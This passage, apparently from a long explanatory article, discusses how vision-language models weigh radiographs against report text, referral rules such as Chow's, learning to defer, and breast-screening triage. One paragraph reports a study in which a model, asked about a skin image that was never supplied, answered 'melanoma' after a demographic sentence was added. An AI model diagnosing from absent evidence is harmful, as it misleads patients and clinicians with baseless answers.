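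The researchers then replaced each patient's text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, so a normal radiograph might come with a description of fluid around the lungs. In a separate test, they kept the text and replaced the radiograph. They also gave the models each input alone. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Image and text | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
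|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Swapping the text made all four models wrong about four times in five, while swapping the image changed almost nothing. Medical training helped only a little. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, fell from 0.76 to 0.28 when the text changed. It scored 0.81 with the text alone, so adding the radiograph made its answers worse. A prompt to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference.

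Restrepo and colleagues also calculated a *negative flip rate*, which is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after a change to the input:

negative flip rate = cases right before the change and wrong after it / cases right before the change

If a model gets 83 of 100 cases right and 65 of those turn wrong after the swap, the negative flip rate is 65/83, or 0.78. Accuracy can stay the same despite such changes, for example if ten of the 83 right answers turn wrong and ten wrong answers turn right, but the negative flip rate would then be 10/83, or 0.12.

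The published rates after the text swap, 0.619 for GPT-5 and 0.660 for Gemini 3 Pro, are too low for this formula. GPT-5 was right in 83% of cases before the swap and 18% after, so at least 65 of every 83 correct answers must have flipped, a rate of at least 0.78. The minimum for Gemini 3 Pro is 0.80. Dividing by all cases instead of the originally correct ones would explain Gemini's figure but not GPT-5's. The accuracies are safer to rely on than these rates.

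### What the swaps measure

Both swaps produce the same kind of case, a radiograph from a patient with one diagnosis and text from a patient with the other. After the text swap, Restrepo and colleagues scored the answer against the radiograph's diagnosis. After the image swap, they kept the original diagnosis as the correct answer, which now matched the text, not the radiograph. A model that always followed the text would do badly on the first test and well on the second.

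This is why the two scores add up to about 1. GPT-5's are 0.18 and 0.82, and the other pairs in the table sum to within 0.02 of 1. The stable score after an image swap therefore adds little evidence beyond the first result. If the researchers had scored GPT-5 against the new radiograph, it would have been right about 18% of the time.

The labels also favour the text. They come from software that extracts findings from radiology reports, so an answer counts as correct if it matches what the original radiologist wrote. If the models received that report, their input contained something close to the answers, which would explain why the text alone did as well as both inputs together.

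It isn't clear whether the models received the report. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text in one place as a report of the radiological findings and in another as the "clinical indication/history", which would come from the request form. The scores don't settle the question, because an accuracy of 0.83 from text alone seems high for a request form but low for a full report when the labels come from reports.

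The result is more worrying if the text is a request form than if it is a radiologist's report. A request form contains no reading of the image, so letting it overrule the radiograph is a serious mistake. Following a report is much easier to defend. Suppose that a model reads the image correctly 67% of the time and the text correctly 83% of the time, as GPT-5 did, and that the errors are independent and normal and abnormal cases are equally common. When the two readings conflict, the text reading is right in 71% of cases, so a model with no other information should follow it.

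In the experiment, however, the text came from the wrong patient in every conflict, whereas in real conflicts the report is often right. The fall to 0.18 therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would be wrong about real conflicts. It does show that the image had almost no influence on GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 scored 0.18 after the text swap and 0.82 after the image swap, and a model that read the text equally well but ignored the radiograph would score about 0.17 and 0.83.

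A model that behaved as GPT-5 did in this test would answer "no" for nearly all the patients on the invented ward with an image score near 0.80 and a negative report. About half of them have a pneumothorax, and nearly all of those would stay on routine observation. The ward could get the same result by always following the report, without paying for a model. It would also lose the classifier's evidence. An image score of 0.80 multiplies the prior odds by 36, while a yes-or-no reading that is right 67% of the time, on normal and abnormal images alike, multiplies them by only about two.

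### Irrelevant history

Restrepo and colleagues found that the two strongest models were much better at ignoring text that didn't apply to the current image. They had GPT-5 write up to five earlier reports for each patient, dated three to 12 months before the radiograph. Four covered other parts of the body, such as a brain MRI or a knee radiograph, and one was an earlier chest radiograph. Every earlier report had the opposite result from the current radiograph, normal if it was abnormal and abnormal if it was normal.

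With all five reports added, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Their negative flip rates stayed below 0.03. Accuracy fell much more for some smaller models, from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5.

This is a strength for a system that retrieves old records automatically, and it shows that the best models don't give all text equal weight. But the current text was still in the prompt, so a model could do well by relying on the right text without using the image. The dates and body parts also made the irrelevant reports easy to recognise. A report on the same body part from the day before a procedure would be harder to recognise as irrelevant.

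The wording of the question had some effect too. Restrepo and colleagues asked it in four equivalent ways and measured agreement by kappa. In the experiment with swapped inputs, kappa was about 0.75 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so rewording the question would change some answers with the same patient data. In the history experiment, kappa was about 0.95.

### Answering without the image

A model may make little use of the image even when there is no report to follow. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave five vision-language models with public weights a radiograph and a question, such as whether a named finding was present, but no clinical history. They also tested two language models given only the question and a simple classifier given only the image.

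For each question about a finding, the researchers replaced the radiograph with one from another patient, first with the same label for that finding and then with the opposite label. If a model uses the finding to answer, its answers should change much more often when the label is opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label was opposite and 13.6% when it was the same, so its answers hardly depended on the finding.

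The other three models changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when shown a second radiograph with the opposite label, and about a quarter when it had the same label. They clearly used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers even when the second radiograph contradicted them. They probably kept some of those answers because they misread the second radiograph, not because they ignored it, since none of the three was especially accurate.

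The models' overall scores would not have revealed any of this. One of the language models, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% of all questions correctly without seeing the radiographs, more than two of the five vision-language models did. On a subset in which every finding was present, so that "yes" was always correct, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes". Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the questions that required the image. On that measure, the best vision-language model, Gemma-4-26B, beat the text-only model by 10.4 percentage points.

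The image-only classifier, a logistic regression on features from an existing image model, did better still. Its balanced accuracy was at least 3.2 points higher than every vision-language model's on the questions they shared. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers fitted the classifier to radiographs from the same collection, including some from the test. However, it was no more accurate on the test radiographs it had been fitted to than on the others. Its higher accuracy is a good reason to keep a dedicated classifier in the system, even if a vision-language model also looks at the image.

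### When more evidence gives a worse answer

A single model might do better if it received less evidence. In *ActiveMedAgent*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that reveals evidence step by step. After each step, a language model (GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini) ranks the possible diagnoses, and a small separate network decides whether to request another piece of evidence or stop. The researchers trained that network on past cases, rewarding requests that moved the correct diagnosis up the list and penalising their cost.

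They found 175 cases that the system got right with selected evidence but the same language model got wrong with all the evidence. In one, GPT-4o-mini ranked an eye patient's correct diagnosis first when given clinical measurements and a set of biomarkers, but fourth when also given two other kinds of image evidence.

The count of 175 successes overstates the benefit because it leaves out the cases where the full evidence helped. On picture puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a collection of skin lesions, selecting evidence raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Given the stated test sizes, that is a net gain of about a dozen cases across both models. The gains were larger on the eye collection, at 6 and 13 points, but nearly all of its accuracy figures are exact multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests far fewer test cases than the roughly 500 implied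 by the stated split. Failures elsewhere probably offset most of the 175 successes. Running any inconsistent model twice would also produce some cases that only one run got right.

A second experiment gives better evidence that extra material can lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues added two irrelevant items to the puzzles and gave each model everything at once. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 48.8% for GPT-4o and from 54.3% to 46.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model. These drops are much larger than those Restrepo and colleagues found for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Irrelevant material may interfere more with choosing among several diagnoses than with answering yes or no.

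For the invented patient, selecting evidence would mean withholding either the radiograph or the report. That would remove the conflict without settling it, and the system would need a basis for choosing which one to withhold. Ma and colleagues don't conclude that clinicians should prefer less evidence.

### Systems that ask for another test

A more promising design gives each kind of evidence to a separate model, or agent, and uses another model to combine their conclusions. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for cancers of the digestive tract, modelled on the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. One agent interprets images from inside the gut, and three others process the medical notes, the radiology reports and the laboratory results. A fifth agent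 writes the final report.

Before it does, the system compares the image agent's estimate of the cancer stage with the stage in the radiology reports. If they differ by more than one level, the system flags the discrepancy and prompts the final agent to recommend a pathology test instead of forcing a consensus. For the invented patient, a similar rule might trigger a request for a second radiograph or a CT scan.

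Three senior cancer specialists rated the system's reports at 4.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.76 for a single model trained on the same cases. Those ratings cover everything from medical accuracy to writing style, so they don't show how much the conflict rule contributed. The single model also lacked the step that summarises each kind of evidence separately, which may account for much of the difference.

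The system detects conflicts using a fixed rule that its designers wrote, not a model's judgment. This is an advantage because a hospital can inspect and test the rule. But the rule has to suit the treatment decision, and this one does not flag a difference of one stage even when it would change the treatment.

Separate agents are not necessarily independent, either. In the system Zhang and colleagues built, the agents that read the notes, reports and laboratory results use the same underlying language model as the agent that combines their conclusions, so their mistakes may overlap.

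Agents can also debate a diagnosis in writing, but their disagreements may be hard to find. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, interviewed eight clinicians, one of them a vet, after they had tried such a system on rare diseases. Seven said that disagreement between agents was useful to know about but difficult to detect in the long transcripts. One pointed out that a dissenting colleague interrupts a real meeting, while in the transcript the opposing views appeared unmarked in neighbouring paragraphs. Kuai and colleagues responded with a display that marks conflicts and lets a clinician intervene. They regard fully automated diagnosis of rare diseases as unrealistic.

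When a multi-agent system asks for a further test or shows the conflict to a clinician, it is using a form of referral rather than settling the conflict alone. This may be a good choice, because new evidence can resolve a conflict that another reading of the same radiograph might not.

### The case for letting the model decide

There are still serious arguments for accepting a model's answer. A pneumothorax can get worse while a case waits for review, and a model can produce an answer at any hour. In a hospital with no radiologist on duty overnight, the case may otherwise have to wait until morning. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the growing volume of medical data burdens clinicians and contributes to inconsistent decisions and delays. Every referred case adds to that burden, but whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many cases the system refers and what the reviews find.

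Clinicians also make mistakes. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists read 200 radiographs, half of which showed the finding in question. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and they disagreed on 19% of the images. A designer who treats the reviewer's answer as the truth will therefore be wrong fairly often. Some of the radiologists' apparent errors may instead be errors in the labels, which came largely from reports.

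But human error is a reason to use the model only if the model makes fewer errors. On the same 200 radiographs, the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists had some advantage because they saw the images at a higher resolution, but they had no patient history and no second signal directing them to a particular area, both of which a reviewer on the ward would have.

The arguments from speed and staffing are stronger, but they support automation in general. The pooling formula is also immediate and needs no clinician, and its weights are visible. A vision-language model is worth using only if it makes better decisions than the formula from the same image and report. The text-swap results make that doubtful for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The system also cannot simply accept the model's confident answers and refer the rest, because stated confidence can be a poor indicator of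 which answers are right.

A vision-language model could still serve as an extra reader of the radiograph. The system would withhold the report from the model, so that the text couldn't dominate its answer, and treat that answer as a third signal. At GPT-5's accuracy on images alone, this would add little. The invented patient's pooled probability is 0.53. If the model's errors were independent of the other two signals, a "yes" would raise this probability to about 0.69 and a "no" would lower it to about 0.35. Both are above the ward's threshold of 0.20, so the doctor would go to the bedside either way. A more accurate model could change the decision, but its errors would probably overlap with the classifier's, which would weaken its evidence.

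GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer their developers' newest models, and a later model may weigh images and text better. A hospital can test the exact version it plans to use, since the swap test needs only the model's answers and labeled radiographs. The hospital keeps each report fixed, replaces the radiograph first with one that has the same diagnosis and then with one that has the opposite diagnosis, and compares how often the answer changes. If the two rates are similar, the model isn't using the finding in the image.

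Passing that test would show that the image affects the model's decisions, but not that the model gives it the right weight. To check the weight, the hospital needs real cases from its own records in which the classifier and the report disagreed and CT or follow-up confirmed the diagnosis. It can then compare the model's decisions on those cases with those of the pooling formula and of a rule that always follows the report.

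## Deciding which cases go to a clinician

A pooling formula or a vision-language model can produce an answer for every patient, but the system can refer some patients to a clinician instead of acting on that answer. Referral makes sense when its expected loss is lower than that of the best decision the system could make alone.

### Chow's rule

Most work on referral starts from a rule that Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for a referral, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, "no" when it is below *c*, and refer the case when it is in between. With *c* at 0.2, the system refers patients with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, because either answer would have more than a 20% chance of being wrong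 and so a higher expected penalty than a referral. If *c* is above 0.5, the system never refers anyone, because even a random guess has an expected penalty of only 0.5.

This version treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and it doesn't separate the price of a review from the mistakes a reviewer makes. A ward needs both distinctions. For a patient with probability *p*, the average costs of the three options are:

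routine observation = p × cost of a miss

sending the doctor = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

referral = cost of a review + e × [p × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm]

Here *e* is the reviewer's error rate, and the system picks the option with the lowest expected loss. For illustration, we again assume values: a loss of 100 for a miss, 20 for a false alarm and 2 for a review, with the reviewer wrong in 5% of cases whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax. The table applies these figures to the running case, first using each score alone and then using the four pooled probabilities from the earlier formulas. The last column gives the reviewer error rate at which referral stops having the lowest expected loss.

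| Probability used | Routine observation | Send the doctor | Refer | Cheapest option | Referral pays below this error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report score, 0.03 | 3.0 | 19.4 | 3.1 | Routine observation | 4% |
| Image score, 0.80 | 80.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | Send the doctor | 2% |
| Pooled, 0.11 | 11.0 | 17.8 | 3.4 | Refer | 31% |
| Pooled, 0.26 | 26.0 | 14.8 | 4.0 | Refer | 31% |
| Pooled, 0.42 | 42.0 | 11.6 | 4.7 | Refer | 18% |
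| Pooled, 0.53 | 53.0 | 9.4 | 5.1 | Refer | 12% |

Each score alone supports an automatic decision, in opposite directions, although the report score does so only narrowly. All four pooled probabilities support referral.

With these values, referral has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 0.03 and 0.71. The system only needs to know which range a patient's probability falls in, and the width of this range makes that easier. This matters because, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects, Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. All four pooling formulas lead to the same action once referral is available, whereas the choice of formula could change the action when the ward had to choose between the doctor and routine observation.

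With these costs, the threshold for choosing between the two automatic options is 20/120, or about 0.17, slightly below the ward's 0.20. A false alarm cost of 25 would match the ward's threshold exactly and wouldn't change any decision in the table.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Referral is no longer worthwhile once the reviewer errs in about 12% of cases with a pooled probability of 0.53, or about 31% of cases with a pooled probability of 0.11. The limit is stricter at 0.53 because sending the doctor is already a fairly good decision without review, and a reviewer who wrongly says "no pneumothorax" would reverse it.

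A 12% limit is hard to meet. The two radiologists in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues were wrong on 14% and 18% of their radiographs. On the invented ward, radiologists miss a quarter of pneumothoraces and raise false alarms in 2% of other patients. If the reviewer read the radiograph again with the same accuracy, referring a case at 0.53 would have an expected loss of 2 + 0.25 × 53 + 0.02 × 9.4, or about 15.4, against 9.4 for sending the doctor. That calculation is generous to referral because it assumes that the second reading wouldn't repeat the first one's mistakes. At 0.11, the same reviewer would still be worthwhile, with an expected loss of 5.1 against 11 for not sending the doctor.

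So if the ward trusts the value of 0.53, it should refer this patient only when the review will be better than an ordinary second reading, for example because the reviewer knows where the classifier marked air or has another image. Otherwise the ward should send the doctor without a review.

A single error rate for the reviewer is also a simplification. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians saw an AI's predictions for some patients but not others. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from clinicians following bad advice, but it increased the number of diseases they missed. Misses do more harm than false alarms here, so a designer should enter the reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate separately.

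The probabilities can fail in a similar way. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, 2026) tested models that use several kinds of intensive care data and refer their uncertain predictions. Referral often made performance on the remaining cases substantially worse. The models were uncertain about many correct predictions and confident about many wrong ones, especially for rarer conditions, and the usual summary measures hid the problem. Only 10% of patients on the ward have a pneumothorax, so a designer should check the referral rule separately on those patients.

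### Measuring the disagreement

The cost rule uses only the pooled probability, which can hide a disagreement between the image and the report, as it did for the two patients at 0.50 earlier. The rule can therefore miss a patient who needs a review. For a patient on the ward with an image score of 0.97 and a report score of 0.03, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.90, and the cost rule would send the doctor without a review. But if the image evidence deserved only half its weight, the probability would be 0.35, well inside the range for referral. A measure of disagreement can identify patients like this one.

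The simplest measure of disagreement is the difference between the two log-odds. In the running case, the log-odds are 1.39 for the image and −3.48 for the report, a difference of 4.86, so the image odds are about 129 times the report odds. The prior is part of both scores, so it cancels out and the difference reflects only the evidence.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is less sensitive to tiny probabilities. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the probability is 0.50:

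H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

divergence = H(average of the two scores) − average of the two entropies

For the running case, the average score is 0.415, with an entropy of 0.979. The separate entropies are 0.722 and 0.194, which average 0.458, so the divergence is 0.52. Divergence ranges from 0 for identical scores to 1 for certain but opposite scores. For comparison, in *Hearsay* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to diagnose a skin image without supplying one. The model refused every time until they added a sentence describing the patient as a 65-year-old white man, after which it answered "melanoma" 94% of the time. The divergence between the two sets of answers was 0.83.

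Neither measure depends on the ward's threshold. Scores of 0.03 and 0.001 differ by 3.4 in log-odds, but both lead to routine observation. Scores of 0.15 and 0.25 lead to opposite actions, although they differ by only 0.6. The divergence is about 0.01 for both pairs. A designer should therefore check whether the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, then use one of the measures to see how far apart they are.

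A different test, conformal prediction, uses past patients with known diagnoses to give each new patient a set of possible answers, built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The set may be "pneumothorax", "no pneumothorax" or both. If the image's set and the report's set don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong.

The 90% has to hold separately for patients with and without the finding. Otherwise a system on this ward could reach it by answering "no pneumothorax" for everyone. Under this requirement, a negative report can't exclude a pneumothorax at the 90% level, because radiologists on the ward miss 25% of them. The report's set therefore has to contain both answers, so it overlaps with the image's set and the test doesn't flag the running case. At a 70% level, the negative report's set would contain only "no pneumothorax", and the conflict would appear. The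 test's result depends heavily on the level the designer chooses.

### Disagreement doesn't always mean doubt

A combined model can be very accurate on cases where its inputs conflict. *CheXFuse* (2026) compared image-only and text-only models with one that takes both a chest radiograph and masked text. The researchers trained the models three times with different random starting points. The image-only and text-only models disagreed every time on 38 test cases, and the combined model was right on 37 of them.

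But the text-only model was right in the same 37 of the 38 cases. In the remaining case, the image-only model correctly identified an abnormality that both other models missed. The combined model gave the same answer as the text-only model in all 38 cases, so always using the text-only model's answer would have worked equally well. This is good evidence that the text was reliable in this collection, but weak evidence that the combined model could identify the more reliable input.

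It still shows when referral would be wasteful. Of the 38 patients, 24 had an abnormality. With the ward's illustrative costs, reviewing all 38 patients would cost 210, made up of 76 for the reviews and 134 for the reviewer's expected errors. Accepting the combined model's answers would cost 100, for its single miss. If a designer finds a similar pattern in local cases, the system should follow the reliable signal and save the reviewer's time.

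### A knee system that flags both

*OA-MAP* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of warning. The system predicts whether knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint wears down, will get worse. Separate models produce scores from an MRI scan, radiograph measurements and clinical data such as age and pain, and a further model combines all the data to make the final prediction.

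The system asks for a clinician's review when the average of three kinds of uncertainty, each from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. *Prediction uncertainty* is 1 when a model's score is exactly at its decision threshold and falls to 0 as the score moves to either end of the scale. The system averages it across the three separate models. *Conflict uncertainty* is an average over the three pairs of models, where a pair counts as 0 if its predictions match and as the difference between its scores if they are opposite. *Evidence uncertainty* is high when published studies don't support the links that the models rely on.

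In the worked example, the MRI score was 0.758 and the clinical score 0.552, both above their thresholds. The radiograph score was 0.512, just below its threshold of 0.532. Prediction uncertainty was 0.781, evidence uncertainty 0.860 and conflict uncertainty only 0.096. The average of the three uncertainties was 0.579, so the system flagged the case for review. If the models had all agreed and nothing else had changed, the average would have been 0.547, and the system would still have flagged the case.

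Averaging can also hide strong conflicts. Two signals that conflict strongly are usually both far from the threshold, so prediction uncertainty is low and brings the average down. For the invented patient, with a threshold of 0.20 for both scores, conflict uncertainty would be 0.77 but prediction uncertainty only 0.20. Without the literature component, the average would be 0.485, and the system wouldn't flag her. It would be safer to set a separate limit for each kind of uncertainty and refer the patient when either is too high. This would be an easy change because the system already reports the components separately.

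The literature component is also an odd reason to refer a patient. A gap in published research may be a good reason to doubt a model, but a clinician can't fill that gap by looking at one patient's scan.

Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 patients. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen patient who got worse had a higher model score than one who didn't. For joint damage, this was 0.80 for both the combined model and MRI alone. For pain, it was 0.68 for the combined model. They did not test whether the flagged predictions were wrong more often than the others, or whether reviews improved the predictions.

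### When there are more cases than reviewers

In the earlier table of 10,000 patients with shared errors, the classifier and the report disagreed about 1,166 patients. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take about 58 hours. A ward that can manage only 200 reviews has to choose which patients to review.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove that the best policy under a fixed limit on reviews is to refer the cases where a review is expected to improve most on the automatic decision, until the reviewers have no time left. If they have time for 2% of patients, the cut-off is the expected improvement that only 2% of patients exceed. A designer can estimate this cut-off from past cases.

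On the ward, the saving from referral is the cost of the best automatic option minus the cost of referral. It is largest, at about 13, when the probability is near 0.17 and the two automatic options cost the same. The four pooled values for the invented patient give savings of 7.6, 10.8, 6.9 and 4.3, in the order of the table. If reviewers have time only for cases that save at least 6, the range of probabilities for referral shrinks from 0.03–0.71 to about 0.09–0.46, and a patient with a pooled probability of 0.53 gets a doctor without a review. This shortage of reviewers has the same effect as raising the cost of a review from 2 to 8.

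The choice of formula matters again under this limit, because three of the four pooled values would still lead to a review. The proof also assumes that savings vary smoothly from case to case, so the system needs the actual scores from each signal. If it kept only a yes or no from each, all patients with the same combination of results would have the same saving, and it couldn't rank them against each other.

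Pugnana and colleagues also make a good argument against letting the reviewer's answer simply replace the system's. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four classes a case belongs to. The model has access to one fact and the expert to the other. Each alone is right half the time, so no rule for choosing between their answers can do better, but a system that combines the two facts is always right.

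The ward could do the equivalent by treating the reviewer's answer as a third signal and pooling it with the other two. A "no" from a reviewer with a 5% error rate would lower the probability from 0.53 to about 0.06, assuming independent errors. If the reviewer were wrong more than about 15% of the time, a "no" would leave the probability above 0.17 and the ward would still send the doctor, so asking the reviewer would not change the decision.

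### The two directions of disagreement

Review is urgent when the classifier is positive for pneumothorax and the report is negative, because ward staff believe the patient is clear and may have no other reason to check. When the report is positive and the classifier negative, staff already know about the possible pneumothorax. The main risk is then unnecessary treatment, so the review can usually wait, provided it happens before anyone inserts a chest drain.

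The cost of referral should also include the effect of delay. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which this cost can vary from case to case. Suppose that waiting for a review adds a cost of 10 if the patient has a pneumothorax. At a pooled probability of 0.53, the expected cost of referral rises from 5.1 to 10.4, so sending the doctor immediately now has the lower expected cost, at 9.4. At 0.11, the expected cost of referral rises only from 3.4 to 4.5, and referral is still the best choice. A slow review queue at night could therefore justify a different rule from the one the ward uses during the day.

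In the table with shared errors, the classifier alone was positive in 1,018 of the 1,166 disagreements, and the report alone was positive in the other 148. In a single queue, those 148 cases could easily wait behind the rest, so a designer might reserve some review time for each direction of disagreement. *Abstaining Classification* describes an earlier method that minimises cost while keeping the share of referred cases under a limit. The paper's own version uses two limits instead of one.

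### Learning when to defer

A designer can train a second model to decide which cases to refer, instead of setting penalties and thresholds by hand. Researchers call this learning to defer. The training data consist of past cases with the classifier's output, a clinician's answer and the true diagnosis. In the usual form, each case that the system keeps adds a penalty of 1 if the classifier was wrong. Each case that it refers adds a fixed penalty for the clinician's time, plus 1 if the clinician was wrong. The second model is trained to keep the total penalty low.

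Pugnana and colleagues note that most of this research assigns no penalty for using the clinician's time. A model trained that way will refer a case for even a tiny gain in accuracy. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that designers fit learned rules on data resembling the place of use, so these rules are also sensitive to a change in the prior.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) described a simpler approach for breast screening, called decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their classifier gave each mammogram a score. It marked examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and it left the rest to the radiologist without showing its prediction. In practice, the system would warn about a suspicious examination only if the radiologist disagreed, having judged it normal or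 benign.

On 82,851 examinations from two screening sites that had not supplied training data, the classifier alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% compared with 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% compared with 93.4%. The combined approach had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and a specificity 1.0 point higher, while the classifier correctly classified 63.0% of examinations as normal.

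This was a simulation on past cases, and it assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the classifier, right or wrong. It included only cancers that screening had detected, so it couldn't count any that both radiologists had missed. Vara, which developed the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* that when past cases are few, many pairs of thresholds like these fit them equally well but lead to different decisions for new patients. Their system, CoDoC (published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023), instead estimates how often the classifier and the clinician are right at each confidence score. It smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases have less influence, and defers to the clinician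 wherever the smoothed estimates favour doing so. CoDoC doesn't change the classifier, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

In UK breast screening, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, compared with two radiologists and a third opinion where needed. It also saved 1.4 readings per case, about two-thirds of the workload. The summary reports 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded specificities imply about 20%. For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial classifiers. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have made a significant difference.

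CoDoC decides whether to defer before the clinician has read the image, so it can't use disagreement between the classifier and the report. On the ward, the report already exists, so a designer could give a similar model both the classifier's score and a score from the report. This might help where the classifier's confidence alone isn't informative enough.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, applied a method like CoDoC to liver scarring. Their system chose between a classifier and existing radiology reports, which is closer to the ward's situation. In the main test, it deferred to the radiologist's report for 36 of 192 patients. In 23 of these, the result matched the tissue diagnosis or came closer to it. On an accuracy index where 1 is perfect, the combined system scored 0.92, the reports alone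 0.91 and the classifier alone 0.90. A deferral rule that works may add little when the classifier and the radiologist are both already good and make many of the same mistakes.

### Choosing whether to show the AI's advice

In September 2026, Sun, Strong and Noble at Oxford tested a system that could accept the AI's answer or ask a radiologist, with the extra option of showing the radiologist the AI's advice (*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*). They used questions about 14 findings and 324 chest radiographs that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance.

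On average, the AI was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9% and the radiologists with AI advice 92.3%. Ordinary learned deferral, which could choose only between the AI and the unaided radiologists, reached 92.0%, no better than always using the AI. When the system could also choose radiologists with AI advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system referred 38.2% of cases.

This is a large improvement from three readers of nearly equal accuracy, but the system also reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding. Without the radiograph or the AI's score, it had to choose the same reader for every patient for a given finding, so in effect it had learned which reader was best for each of the 14 findings. Adding basic image features to the best model lowered its accuracy to between 93.1% and 94.4%.

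Such a list could reduce errors from about 8% to 2.5% only if AI advice helped a great deal with some findings and did nearly as much harm with others, because seeing the advice changed the radiologists' average by only 0.4 percentage points. These readers may have responded that way, but a pattern this extreme needs confirmation on new patients. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with 20 random splits of the same 324 radiographs, so the narrow reported spread of 0.5 points doesn't show how much the result would vary in another hospital.

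The "radiologist" in the test was a composite: different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers into one. A pooled opinion is often better than an individual's, and it isn't available to a ward at night. The paper also identifies the AI as CheXbert, one of the text models mentioned earlier, so it isn't clear which program read the images.

The result held on two larger collections, with accuracies of 98.8% and 96.9%. But those tests simulated the AI's answers and the effect of its advice, using error rates that differed between findings. A system designed to detect such differences should find them. Ordinary deferral also beat every individual reader on these collections, which makes its failure on the real data harder to interpret.

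The study claims to be the first test of learned deferral on real medical images with human readings, but both CoDoC and the liver study used real clinicians' decisions. It adds a comparison of readings with and without AI advice. A hospital could make the same comparison for each finding to decide whether reviewers should see the classifier's output. The data don't yet support making that choice patient by patient.

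### Triage in breast screening

Breast screening has the most evidence on referring uncertain cases, because programmes read many mammograms and most are normal. Verboom and colleagues (2025) studied a strategy in which the AI decides only when its estimated uncertainty is low. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI gives each examination a probability of cancer and an estimate of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, a woman with a low probability of cancer gets a normal result, and a woman with a high probability returns for more tests. Two radiologists read all other examinations.

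AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study of 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 15,522 women. The hybrid strategy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, similar to the rates with two radiologists. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations. The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious area. Entropy depends only on how close a probability is to 0.50, so referring cases with high entropy is much like using Chow's rule to refer those with probabilities in a middle range. In the RSNA press release, one of the researchers said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist's reading.

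Screening programmes can save more work by ranking women by risk alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a commentary by Yao and Chae (2026), describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 examinations, which was also retrospective. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI rated high risk, their reading volume would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. Either kind of triage would miss a confident false negative, because there is no second signal to compare it with.

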